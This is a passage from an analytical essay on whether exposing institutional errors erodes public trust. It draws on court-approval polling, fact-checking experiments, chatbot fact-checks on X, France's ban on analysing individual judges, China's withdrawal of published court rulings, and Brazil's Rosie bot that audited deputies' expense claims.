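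Shapiro goes further and argues that the only legitimacy that matters is whether the Court gets the law right. That is a defensible standard for judges, but it does not settle whether people will obey a ruling they think is wrong. In *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court*, Somin (2026), a law professor who helped bring the tariff case, is more cautious. He agrees that popularity is weak evidence of a decision's quality, especially as most Americans cannot name a single justice. But he thinks public opinion matters because it helps protect the courts when either party attacks their power to strike down laws.

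### What low support has changed

There is little sign so far that the public wants officials to ignore the courts, even though many people disapprove of the Supreme Court's performance. In mid-2025, when the Court's approval was 49%, Marquette Law School's *New poll national survey finds majority support for recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions* reported that large majorities supported the courts' authority and that majorities opposed calls to impeach judges.

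A weak court might also avoid defiance by issuing less demanding rulings. In July 2026, 54% of Americans thought the Supreme Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings that Trump might refuse to obey. If they are right, even perfect compliance would be little evidence of the Court's strength, because it would have avoided the cases most likely to provoke defiance. The Court's decisions against Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship and the Federal Reserve make general avoidance unlikely, though the justices could still be cautious in particular cases. The same concern applies to any court deciding whether to restrain a powerful AI company.

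Support for reforming the Court has grown, but most of the growth came early. In 2019, 42% of Americans wanted to add justices. In nine Marquette polls between 2021 and May 2026, the figure stayed between 48% and 54%, while approval of the Court varied much more. *Dobbs* did move Democrats, though. In the panel of Clark and colleagues, their support for term limits rose 7.8 points relative to Republicans' after the leak and another 7.9 after the ruling. Term limits now have the support of 79% of the public, including most Republicans, but would probably require a constitutional amendment. Both reforms were still proposals in September 2026.

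The ethics scandals led the Supreme Court to publish its first written code of conduct in November 2023, after months of reports about the justices' gifts and travel. Lower federal judges have had one for much longer. The Court's code contained no means of enforcement, and the justices kept the power to judge their own conduct, unlike British MPs after the expenses scandal. In Marquette's September 2026 poll, 89% of Americans favoured enforcing a strict ethics code for the justices.

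## Fact-checks and warnings about misinformation

Journalists have exposed errors for years by publishing fact-checks, which compare a public statement with the evidence and rate it true, false or something in between. Chatbots now do this too, and mass AI auditing could cover official statements along with other records. Researchers have tested fact-checks in many experiments, which provide some of the best evidence on how regular correction affects readers.

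A correction can change whether people believe a claim and, separately, how much they trust the speaker, the news media or public institutions in general. Someone who learns that a minister got the crime figures wrong may still think well of the minister, or may stop believing any official figures.

### Corrected facts and unmoved voters

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied both effects during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In his speech to the Republican convention, Donald Trump had described rising crime in America, although FBI figures showed a long-term fall. The researchers showed articles about the speech to two samples of about 1,200 and 3,000 people. Some versions included only Trump's claim, while others added the FBI figures. Further versions also included a response from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the figures or suggested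 that the FBI could not be trusted.

Trump's supporters largely accepted the correction. On a five-point scale where higher numbers indicate a belief that crime has risen, those in the smaller sample averaged 4.17 after reading the claim alone and 3.31 after also reading the FBI figures. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

The researchers ran a similar test on the night of the first presidential debate, correcting Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. His supporters again adopted more accurate beliefs. Five days later, those who had seen the correction were 15 percentage points less likely to think he had won the debate, but they liked him about as much as before and were just as likely to vote for him. Oscar Barrera and colleagues likewise found that correcting Marine Le Pen's claims about refugees during France's 2017 presidential campaign improved voters'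 knowledge without reducing support for her.

British voters behaved similarly after the expenses scandal, when many believed that their MP had overclaimed but voted on other grounds. Trump was also already well known for exaggerating, so one more false statement was unlikely to produce a disappointment effect. Both American experiments corrected a single claim, and a long series of corrections might have done more damage.

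The correction changed what Trump's supporters believed about crime, but it also lowered their trust in the federal statistics it cited. In the smaller sample, they rated the accuracy of those statistics at 3.0 out of 4 after reading Trump's claim alone, and at 2.7 when the article also used the statistics to correct him. The fall was 0.46 points when the article also reported that Manafort rejected the figures. In the larger sample, the fact-check alone lowered the rating by only 0.11 points, which could be chance, but the fall was a statistically significant 0.21 when Manafort disputed the figures.

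This result is awkward for AI audits, which would often use one public body's records to expose another's failure. An audit that used a statistics office's data to contradict a popular minister might not hurt the minister's standing, but it might make the minister's supporters trust the office somewhat less.

News outlets can also lose trust when they admit their own mistakes. In American experiments, readers who saw an outlet correct its reporting had more accurate beliefs but trusted the outlet less. Messages from third parties questioning the report had similar but smaller effects. The Dutch financial regulator's apology did less harm to trust, at least among people who read only its press release. Fact-checking other people may help an outlet. *Beyond Belief Correction* cites a 2018 study in which fact-checking raised trust in the media under certain circumstances. Perhaps readers take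 a correction as a sign of carelessness but see a fact-check of someone else as a sign of competence.

### When people start doubting true news

People who constantly hear about falsehoods may begin to doubt accurate information as well, which researchers call a spillover effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested for this effect in May 2017 with about 2,560 Americans (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). Everyone rated the accuracy of six false and three true headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. Others saw four of the false headlines tagged as either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking organizations.

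| What people saw | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The figures for false headlines in the bottom two rows cover only tagged headlines. "Rated false" tags cut the share of people who thought those headlines accurate from 29% to 16%. The general warning lowered belief in false headlines much less, and it lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones.

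The warning's effect on true headlines almost disappeared among people who also saw the "Rated false" tags. Perhaps readers who could see which headlines were false had less reason to doubt the others.

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, focused on how credible people find true news. In January 2022 they divided 1,305 Americans into five groups. The first read a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media. The second read the false article and then a fact-check of it. The third read a warning that misinformation is everywhere, the fourth read a message that misinformation is fairly rare, and the control group read about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four real news items from 0 to 100.

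People who had read the warning found the real news less credible than the control group did, as did people who had read the false article with no correction. Among people who had read both the false article and the fact-check, ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's. The reassuring message made no significant difference either, although people who read it rated the news as more credible than those who read the warning did.

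In late 2022 Emma Hoes and colleagues ran a larger experiment with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of the misinformation problem. They then rated two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale.

In the United States, fact-checks that emphasized who had made the false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true ones by 0.13, so it mostly made people more doubtful of claims in general. In Poland, several of the messages also increased doubt about true claims. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

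The experiment also measured trust in seven groups and institutions, including scientists, journalists and the government. Most of the messages had no measurable effect on trust in any of them. With about 300 people in each experimental group, the study could easily have missed a fall of 0.2 points on the seven-point trust scale, but a large loss of trust is unlikely. People apparently became warier of particular claims without thinking much worse of the institutions.

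When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, the doubt had gone, along with all the other effects, including the useful ones. In other experiments, with nearly 7,000 people, the benefits of fact-checks mostly faded within two weeks.

Attitudes to courts may not recover as quickly between revelations. The participants saw only two posts, and wariness about a news item is much more superficial than diffuse support for a court.

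### How a little doubt can cost more than it saves

Even a small increase in scepticism can do more harm than good if most of what people see is true. Van der Meer and colleagues cite research suggesting that false information makes up less than 1% of the news people consume.

Suppose someone sees 1,000 claims in a month, of which 990 are true and 10 are false. They believe 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they hold 693 true beliefs and 3 false ones. A warning then lowers belief in false claims by 10 percentage points and belief in true claims by 2, leaving them with about 673 true beliefs and 2 false ones. The warning reduced the rate of belief five times as much for false claims as for true ones, but it removed about 20 true beliefs and only one false one.

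More generally, let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *a* the fall in belief in false claims and *b* the fall in belief in true ones. The warning removes more false beliefs than true ones only if:

*f* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the example, at least 17% of claims would have to be false for the warning to break even. Applying the formula to the experimental results gives only rough estimates, because ratings on a four-point scale are not counts of beliefs. The threshold would be 60% (0.12/0.20) for the general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested and about 23% for the American fact-checks that emphasized the speaker, and few people see that much false news.

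This calculation gives every belief equal weight, but believing in a fake cancer cure could do more harm than doubting 20 accurate stories about local politics. In that case, the warning would be worth having. The calculation also assumes that the doubt spreads evenly to everything a person sees in a month, whereas the experiments measured it on a handful of claims, usually within minutes.

Still, the same reasoning applies to public institutions that are usually right. If 2% of an agency's statements are wrong, people who read in a headline that the agency is unreliable may doubt the other 98%.

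### Do specific corrections avoid the problem?

Supporters of fact-checking can fairly reply that vague warnings cause most of this damage and that specific corrections avoid it. The 2017 experiment supports this reply. Neither kind of tag lowered belief in true headlines, and the results for the "Rated false" tags make a drop of more than about 0.05 points unlikely.

The experiment by van der Meer and colleagues gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The false article reduced the credibility of real news when people read it without the fact-check, so the fact-check may have repaired some of that harm. But each group had only about 260 people, and failing to find a significant difference between two groups of that size doesn't show that there was none.

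Hoes and colleagues also compared fact-checks that emphasized the person who made the claim with fact-checks that emphasized the claim itself. They expected the claim-focused style to cast less doubt on true claims. In the United States, only the person-focused style significantly lowered belief in true claims, while in Poland only the claim-focused style did, by 0.16 points. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two styles, so careful wording may not do much to prevent this doubt.

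The fact-checks helped Americans tell true claims from false ones, since they reduced belief in false claims much more than in true ones. The tips and the news coverage did not help people make this distinction. Specific corrections therefore seem safer than general warnings, but the American and Polish results show that they can still make some readers warier of accurate information. The FBI statistics also lost credibility among Trump's supporters, even though the correction was very specific.

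In experiments with more than 6,600 people in Britain, Italy and Germany, comments that called true news false made people less likely to believe it. An audit's false positives could likewise make people doubt accurate records, even if the auditors described each supposed error precisely.

Correcting only some falsehoods can increase belief in the rest, because readers may assume that anything without a label is true. Clayton and colleagues found increases of 0.02 to 0.04 points in belief in untagged false headlines, too small to distinguish from zero but close to what earlier research on this "implied truth" effect had found. Checking every record would avoid this problem, which is one advantage of mass AI auditing over auditing a sample.

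### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

Early results for AI fact-checking were discouraging. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people verdicts on news headlines from an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false. Far more capable models have since replaced that version, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, although a newer model's mistakes could still mislead people.

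Since then, AI fact-checking has become an everyday habit on X (formerly Twitter). Users can tag its built-in chatbot, Grok, under any post and ask whether the post is true. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answers on X. A later version of their research counted about 1.56 million such requests in English between February and September 2025.

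Assessments of Grok's accuracy vary. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) criticized its performance after Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, when users asked it about many posts, including some with AI-generated footage of fake strikes or recycled videos from other conflicts. In the later version of the research by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

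No checker could have scored much higher than 58% against professionals who disagreed on about four posts in ten. The gap between Grok-3 and the humans is well within the margin of error for 188 posts, but an earlier version of the same research found a gap of nearly ten points, so it is not certain that Grok-3 had caught up. Newer models may well do better. The disagreement among the humans is harder to fix, and it would affect any audit that had to judge whether an official statement was misleading, not just whether a sum was wrong.

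Renault and colleagues also found that an AI fact-check can change people's beliefs roughly as much as a professional one. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans reacted to it differently, while verdicts from Perplexity did not divide them. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats, though this doesn't show which party's politicians are checked more. These partisan differences are still a warning for anyone planning AI audits of public institutions, because two systems could reach the same finding and each persuade only part of the public. O'Neill's point that the public has to trust whoever sorts the information applies to chatbots too.

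AI fact-checks often give readers little evidence beyond the verdict itself. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected nearly 48,000 requests that X users made to Grok in January and February 2026. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. If an AI system audited institutions this way, the public would have to either take its word or ignore it.

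### Half of the doubted posts were true

More surprisingly, of the 19,042 posts that people asked about and Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of these verdicts, its ratings matched 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones, and would have put the true share at about 50%. Some people tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. Leaving out requests that looked insincere raised the true share slightly, to 53.2%.

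So people who doubted a post were wrong about half the time, which means a checking service can do a lot of good by telling people that something is accurate. The result doesn't mean that half of the posts on X are false, because people ask about posts that already look suspicious.

Most fact-checkers rarely confirm that a claim is true. Wack and Warren analysed about 118,000 claims checked by 39 professional organizations, and only 8% of the verdicts were "true". X's Community Notes lets volunteers add notes to posts, but it never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and other users rated them helpful more often than they did the critical notes. Grok usually answered within about a minute. When a critical note appeared, it was typically more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. However,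 Grok's answers often reached only a small audience.

Professional fact-checkers have good reasons to concentrate on falsehoods, which are more newsworthy and potentially more harmful. But someone who sees only their verdicts could easily conclude that public figures are almost always wrong, much as someone who hears only about an agency's errors may overestimate its error rate. Correcting each claim precisely would not fix this impression, because it comes from the choice of claims. The news organization Wisconsin Watch instead answers readers' questions, and 74% of its verdicts in the data were "true".

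An AI audit of every court ruling or spending record would also produce many confirmations, and publishing them would take little extra work. Some evidence suggests they would help. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which confirming accurate information strengthened people's belief in it, but they did not observe whether the people who asked Grok believed its answers. People who already distrusted the institution might see a steady supply of reassuring verdicts from an AI system as propaganda.

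## Machine analysis of judges in France and the withdrawal of court records in China

AI can find errors in court rulings, or confirm that judges got things right, only if the rulings stay open to analysis. In 2016 a French tax lawyer used machine learning to compare judges, and in 2019 France made such comparisons a crime. China's courts put more than 140 million judgments online and then began taking some down.

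### What SupraLegem found

While working for Deloitte's French law firm, Michaël Benesty wrote software in his spare time to find the rare rulings against the tax authorities. After hearing that some judges were biased in asylum and immigration cases, he used it to analyze those too. *The Judge Statistical Data Ban* (Benesty, 2019) reports that some judges rejected close to 100% of asylum claims, in hundreds of cases a year, while others in the same court rejected very few, and that these gaps were stable from year to year.

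Benesty and Anthony Sypniewski, an engineer at Google, put the tool on a free website called SupraLegem. The site showed each judge's figures alongside the rulings behind them, so anyone could check the numbers by hand. The two also wrote an article that named particular judges. A month before publishing it, Benesty sent the slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and got no answer. He later learned that the court's outdated web browser could not open them. He writes that he would have removed the names if the court had asked, and that the matter would have ended there.

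Instead, protests began within hours, and judges from all over France emailed Benesty. About two-thirds were angry about the names and insisted there was a mistake but couldn't say where. The other third accepted that there was a problem but still objected to the names. The main union of administrative judges published several articles about the site, both men's employers refused to be associated with it, and the site eventually closed. Most of this account comes from Benesty, who had an obvious interest in how the story was told, and nobody can now use the site to check the figures.

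### Why random assignment matters

Judges can have very different rejection rates because they receive different cases, such as more claims from a country at war or more claims without evidence. But Benesty says French courts assign cases to judges at random. If so, every judge in a court receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, and a large, lasting gap between two of them must come from the judges themselves. Brazil's audit lottery also made municipalities comparable through random selection.

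Chance alone would produce only small gaps. Suppose a court rejects 75% of claims and each judge decides 300. The standard error of a judge's rejection rate is then:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025

About 95% of judges should therefore fall between 70% and 80%. A judge who rejected 98% would be more than nine standard errors above the average, which luck cannot plausibly explain.

The comparison is reliable only to the extent that cases are assigned to judges at random. Jacques-Henri Stahl described one exception in a 2019 article, reprinted in the Conseil d'État's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2021), a civil-service exam paper. Chamber presidents sign the orders that dismiss inadmissible claims as part of their job, so a program that counted signatures would make them look harsher than their colleagues. Stahl adds that French judges often decide in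 panels and deliberate in secret, so a ruling doesn't reveal what each judge thought. Panel rulings should blur the differences between judges, but the presidents' orders could produce a false gap. Benesty does not say whether SupraLegem excluded these orders.

A real gap between two judges shows that people with similar claims got different answers depending on who heard them, which is a serious failing by Tyler's standard of neutral decision-making. It does not show which judge is wrong. The strict judge may be applying the law correctly while the lenient one ignores it, or both may be wrong.

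### What Article 33 forbids

France decided in 2016 to publish all its court rulings, and in 2018 Parliament was working out how. The Senate wanted courts to remove anything that might identify a judge. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, objected that courts would have to cut whole passages, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the rulings. The Assembly chose to leave judges' names in and restrict how people could use them.

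*Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza et al., 2018) proposed the restriction, which became part of Article 33 of France's justice reform of March 2019. The law bans reusing data that identify judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, the same as for collecting personal data unfairly. The sponsors wanted to stop people from ranking judges, for example by showing that one was more punitive than another or ruled more often for women than for men.

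The word "effect" makes the ban broad. A researcher studying something else could break it by publishing a table that happened to let readers compare judges.

Courts publish judges' names by default and hide them only where disclosure would threaten the safety or privacy of the judges or people close to them. Analysts can still legally compare whole courts. The ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* reports that the head of Prédictice, a French legal analytics company, expected to do this, though he also called the law "a complete shame for our democracy".

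The reform also lets courts refuse requests for copies of rulings if the requests are abusive because of their number or their repetitive or systematic nature. Someone who wanted to audit every ruling would need copies in bulk, so they would have to rely on what the courts chose to put online.

The Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It reasoned that lawmakers wanted to prevent the profiling of judges, because profiling could lead to pressure on them or help litigants choose a favourable court. It rejected complaints that the ban treated litigants unequally or upset the balance between the parties to a case. In its three paragraphs on the ban, the Council did not discuss freedom of expression, which became the main objection.

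### Protecting judges or protecting criticism

Judges' unions had made the case for protection before a commission led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, which planned the opening of court rulings. Benesty, writing later as pommedeterresautee, summarises their evidence in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM) warned that once everyone could compare judges with a benchmark, the media and court managers would press judges to conform, and the careers of those who didn't might suffer. The administrative judges' unions feared that lawyers would label judges as for or against foreigners and ask for them to be removed from cases. All three unions pointed to SupraLegem. A fourth, the Syndicat de la magistrature, wanted names to stay in rulings because it believed judges should not hide.

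The worry about conformity is reasonable. If most judges in a court are too strict, pushing a lenient colleague towards the average makes the court more consistent but less correct.

The worry about litigants choosing their judge is weaker, at least for the asylum cases. Comparisons of judges are most reliable when a court assigns cases at random, but then a claimant can't do much with them except ask a harsh judge to step aside. If claimants can choose, the judges no longer receive similar cases, and the comparisons become less reliable. Litigants could still use figures on whole courts, which Article 33 allows, to decide where to file.

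The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen argue against the ban in Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019). The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict speech only if the restriction has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Langford and Madsen accept, as the European Court of Human Rights has said, that protecting courts from unfounded attacks can be a legitimate aim. But they doubt that this was France's real aim, because the ban seems to them designed to hide variation and bias among judges. They also consider the ban far too broad, because it covers academic work as well as commercial prediction and, on their reading, even ordinary legal scholarship that attributes a doctrine to a particular judge.

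That last reading may go too far. The Constitutional Council described the ban as a measure against profiling through the processing of personal data, which doesn't seem to cover a law professor discussing one judgment. But the ban does cover analysis, and the prison term could deter cautious researchers.

Equal treatment is also an argument against the ban, although the Council rejected the version it heard. Government lawyers and busy law firms regularly appear before the same judges and probably learn their habits, while an asylum seeker may see a judge only once. Published figures would give everyone some of the knowledge that regular litigants already have. They would also help show whether similar claimants get similar treatment, and unequal treatment is hard to correct if nobody is allowed to measure it.

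One of the administrative judges' unions told the Cadiet commission that statistics on individual judges would erode public trust, while an amendment put to the Assemblée nationale in 2018 argued that openness about judges would help restore it. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. A Dutch experiment suggested that learning how courts work strengthens trust in judges, but participants weren't told that the result of a case might depend on which judge heard it.

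Benesty's position seems to have changed. In the 2019 account, SupraLegem was meant to let anyone look for whatever bias they wanted to find. According to the later account, he and Sypniewski were not trying to score judges, and names create an ethical problem without adding anything to the analysis.

### France since the ban

Some researchers still study individual judges without naming them. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used machine learning on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate, to test whether the outcome depends on the judge. To comply with French privacy law, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms. This could be a sensible compromise, because the public could learn how much judges differ without learning who the outliers are. But the protection is weak, because if a researcher released the underlying rulings,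 anyone could find the same texts online with the judges' names included.

*French Administrative Courts Analytics*, a personal web page by ddonatien, analyzes whole courts, with statistics on 768,454 rulings by 41 administrative courts between 2022 and 2026. Court-level figures can hide the differences between judges that Benesty found. A court where half the judges reject 98% of claims and the other half reject 52% has the same 75% average as a court where every judge rejects 75%, but the assigned judge matters much more in the first court, where the assignment could decide the case.

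The ban has not satisfied the judges who wanted their names removed. USM (2025) complained in May 2025 that the risks to court staff had kept growing since the law passed. A month later, USM and the court clerks' group UNSA-SJ asked the justice minister to hide all judges' and clerks' names in published rulings (UNSA-SJ and USM, 2025). That November, the Council of Europe (2025) put slides online that list replacing judges' names with pseudonyms among the ideas still under consideration in France.

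Judges do face real danger. In June 2026 a court gave the head of the far-right outlet Frontières a suspended six-month sentence and a €10,000 fine for disclosing the personal data of immigration lawyers. RTL's *Des attaques intolérables* (2026) reports that people then targeted judges on social media. But someone who wants to abuse a judge over one verdict needs only the judge's name, not a statistical analysis. Article 33 therefore does little to prevent such abuse, and it restricts researchers who pose no danger.

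An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks in all the rulings that courts put online. In June, deputies adopted *Amendement n° 6* (Houlié, 2026), which deleted the article. Houlié argued that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and analyse. French politicians have therefore twice declined to remove judges' names from all published rulings, even though they banned the most revealing use of those names.

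### China's database of judgments

China's courts went much further than France's, both in opening their records and in restricting them. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court told courts to put most of their decisions on a single website, China Judgements Online, though no law required it. According to *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023), the court's leaders hoped publication would curb wrongdoing by lower-level judges, make rulings more consistent and raise the standing of courts that had always been weak. By June 2023 the site held 141 million cases and had recorded more than 100 billion visits, though many of those visits probably came from programs that copy web pages.

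China's public record of court decisions was never complete. Courts could withhold divorce cases, cases involving state secrets and anything else "not suitable for publication". Between 2014 and 2017 they published 67% of first-instance criminal cases, 56% of administrative ones and 41% of civil ones.

Then the flow slowed. Courts uploaded 19.2 million documents in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2022. Liebman and colleagues counted the cases available on the site in October 2023 by the year in which a court decided them, which also captures later deletions. The table gives their counts in thousands:

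| Year of decision | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 187 | 1,014 | 37 |
| 2016 | 1,493 | 7,549 | 384 |
| 2019 | 1,485 | 14,404 | 556 |
| 2020 | 1,260 | 13,965 | 497 |
| 2021 | 635 | 9,643 | 102 |
| 2022 | 177 | 4,939 | 0.9 |

Between 2019 and 2022, the number of available civil cases fell by 66%, criminal cases by 88%, and administrative cases, which include lawsuits against the government, by 99.8%.

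Commentators have offered innocent explanations, including privacy. China's new laws on data security and personal information took effect in late 2021, and a published ruling can cause someone to lose a job or a company to lose its credit. These concerns are real, but they apply at least as much to civil cases as to administrative ones, so they can hardly explain why almost all lawsuits involving the state disappeared. Some of the most recent cases may also not have been uploaded yet, although courts usually post a ruling within a few months.

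The Supreme People's Court also made the remaining cases harder to analyse in bulk. From September 2020, users had to register with a phone number. The site showed at most 600 results per search, capped daily downloads and reportedly blocked programs that copied its pages. Many commercial databases that had reproduced the rulings went offline in 2021, and some of those still online removed the names of courts and judges. These limits would make mass AI auditing close to impossible, though a person looking up one case might barely notice them.

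### Which criminal cases disappeared

Liebman and colleagues had a copy of all 42 million cases that Chinese courts made public between January 2014 and early September 2018. They compared it with the courts' website to see which criminal cases had since been deleted.

Chinese courts had removed hundreds of thousands of court records from public view. By the summer of 2021, people in China had noticed that death sentences, state security cases and prosecutions for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge the authorities sometimes use against peaceful dissidents, were missing. Many foreign observers concluded that China wanted to hide its legal system from outside scrutiny, but Liebman and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. The deleted cases fall into two broad groups: those that might invite criticism of the courts or the legal system, and those that reveal social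 problems or make other state bodies look bad. Officials also seem to have worried about copycat crimes.

Most of the deleted cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues describe a pattern they call "sensitivity contagion", in which a few awkward cases lead officials to remove every case about the same crime. The decisions look reactive and improvised rather than part of a single plan, but together they make the courts and Chinese society look better in the database. The officials did not publish their reasons, so these motives are inferences from what is missing.

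The deletions were smaller than the fall in new postings. About 6.1 million criminal cases decided between 2014 and 2018 were still on the site in October 2023. But removing whole categories can distort an audit even if most records remain online. Suppose 20 of a court's 1,000 rulings contain serious errors, and 15 of those 20 are among the court's 100 rulings on one sensitive crime. If the court withdraws those 100, an auditor will find serious errors in 5 of the remaining 900. The error rate will appear to fall from 2% to 0.6%, even though the court's rulings haven't improved.

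### AI scrutiny for internal use

The Chinese state remained interested in checking its own officials. Liebman and colleagues note that the digital records created for publication also helped courts use AI to monitor and guide judges' decisions. Court leaders can probably see more of the courts' work than ever, although the public can now see much less of it.

The best-known attempt to use AI against corruption is a system called Zero Trust, which the South China Morning Post described in February 2019. It searched government databases closed to the public for signs of embezzlement, favouritism and other abuses, and had helped to catch 8,721 officials since 2012. According to the newspaper, which is the only source for the story, some of the counties that tried the system had switched it off. They may have done so because it worked too well, as a researcher on the project suggested that officials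 were uncomfortable with it. But there were other reasons to hesitate. For example, the system was poor at explaining its flags, so people still had to establish what each official had done.

More recently, authorities in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, have used AI to monitor bidding for public contracts. Companies that rig a tender often leave traces that software is good at finding, such as identical wording in supposedly rival bids.

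Private scrutiny of this kind can still reduce corruption, since fear of legal punishment seems to have restrained Brazil's mayors more than fear of the voters did. It also spares citizens the kind of news that seems to have kept some Mexicans from voting. But the body under scrutiny may be able to turn the system off, as some Chinese counties reportedly did, whereas a Brazilian mayor could not cancel a federal audit. And if the findings stay inside the government, nobody outside can tell whether it acts on all of them or only on those that hurt its rivals.

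### Retreat before trust has changed

French judges were protesting within hours of Benesty's article, long before public opinion could have shifted much, and China's courts started deleting cases without waiting for their poll ratings to fall. An institution whose failures are exposed can respond by making later ones harder to find. The public might then trust it as much as before, even though they would have less reason to.

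Exposure was not the only cause in either country. Benesty calls Article 33 the main consequence of what happened in 2016, but France was about to put far more rulings online, and somebody would probably have ranked the judges eventually. In China, the courts withdrew records as the government under Xi Jinping was tightening control over information generally. Liebman and colleagues also suggest that a 2019 scandal over alleged political interference in a contract case may have made the Supreme People's Court more cautious.

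France's retreat was much more open than China's. France kept publishing rulings with the judges' names in them, and its lawmakers debated the ban in public, so critics know what it forbids. In China, even some online posts about the missing cases disappeared.

Courts elsewhere have tolerated this kind of analysis for decades. American scholars have studied the behaviour of individual judges since the 1940s, and the legal publisher LexisNexis bought two companies in the field, Lex Machina and Ravel Law. The steepest recent fall in support for the US Supreme Court followed a ruling on abortion, not the publication of statistics about judges. Researchers have found systematic differences between judges in Norway and Spain, and Sean Rehaag has published work since 2007 on how outcomes in Canadian refugee cases depend on the decision-maker assigned. This tolerance has limits. Either Langford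 or Madsen was threatened with a defamation suit for publishing an index of arbitrators who also worked as lawyers in investment disputes.

Governments may also tolerate analysis more easily when it is slow and few people read it. A scholar who publishes a study every few years is less of a threat than a system that updates every judge's record each night, and proposals to open government to AI scrutiny would have to work even when analysis is that frequent. Many of the agencies that will oversee AI companies are new, so they have less to delete than the courts do. They could instead publish less from the start, for instance by announcing a fine without giving their reasoning. Outsiders would then find it much harder to check whether an agency treats all companies alike.

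## AI audits of public spending in Brazil and the United States

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, publishes its members' expense claims, and in 2016 volunteers wrote a program to check every claim. In 2025 the United States government used AI to look for unnecessary spending. A year later it published a huge file of health payments and invited the public to search it for fraud.

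### Rosie and the deputies' receipts

Brazilian deputies can claim back meals, fuel, travel and other work expenses. Four officials processed about 1,500 of these claims a day by hand, according to HackerNoon's *How an artificial intelligence project is helping*. In an eight-hour day, that left them about 77 seconds for each claim.

The volunteers called their project Operação Serenata de Amor, after a Brazilian chocolate. The name alludes to Sweden's "Toblerone affair", in which a politician bought groceries, including chocolate, with an official credit card. Their program, Rosie, tested every claim, looking for meals that cost far more than usual, invoices with invalid company numbers, and claims that put a deputy in two distant places on the same day. According to Open Knowledge Brasil, the civic group behind the project, Rosie compiled the suspicious claims into a dataset and later covered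 the Senate as well. Rosie also posted the claims it flagged on Twitter, with the deputies' names.

Rosie flagged thousands of claims. Volunteers examined some of them by hand, and in early 2017 they sent the Chamber several hundred complaints. Some deputies repaid money, usually in small sums. But the project could not force anyone to repay, and U4, a research centre on corruption, reports that Rosie's evidence was often too weak for prosecutors to open a case. Public attention faded, and the program is no longer running.

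A receipt can show that a lunch was expensive, but not whether a company that issued a normal-looking invoice did any work. In December 2025 Brazil's federal police searched deputies' properties in an investigation into shell companies that allegedly billed the same allowance for fictitious or irregular rentals. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that a Supreme Court judge gave the police access to the deputies' bank records, and that officers found R$430,000 in cash at one deputy's official residence. The deputies deny wrongdoing. The police needed powers that no group of volunteers has. Brazil's municipal auditors, who could inspect building work in person, were also much better placed than Rosie to turn a suspicion into a case.

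Odilla's *From concerned citizens to civic bots* places such programs at the end of two decades in which Brazilians organised citizen audits and pressed for open data. Rosie's posts came about as close as anything has to a steady stream of small findings that might gradually damage an institution's reputation, but the audience seems to have lost interest before that happened. This is mildly reassuring about legitimacy, but it also removed most of the pressure on deputies, because publicity was the project's only sanction.

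### The tool that chose contracts to cancel

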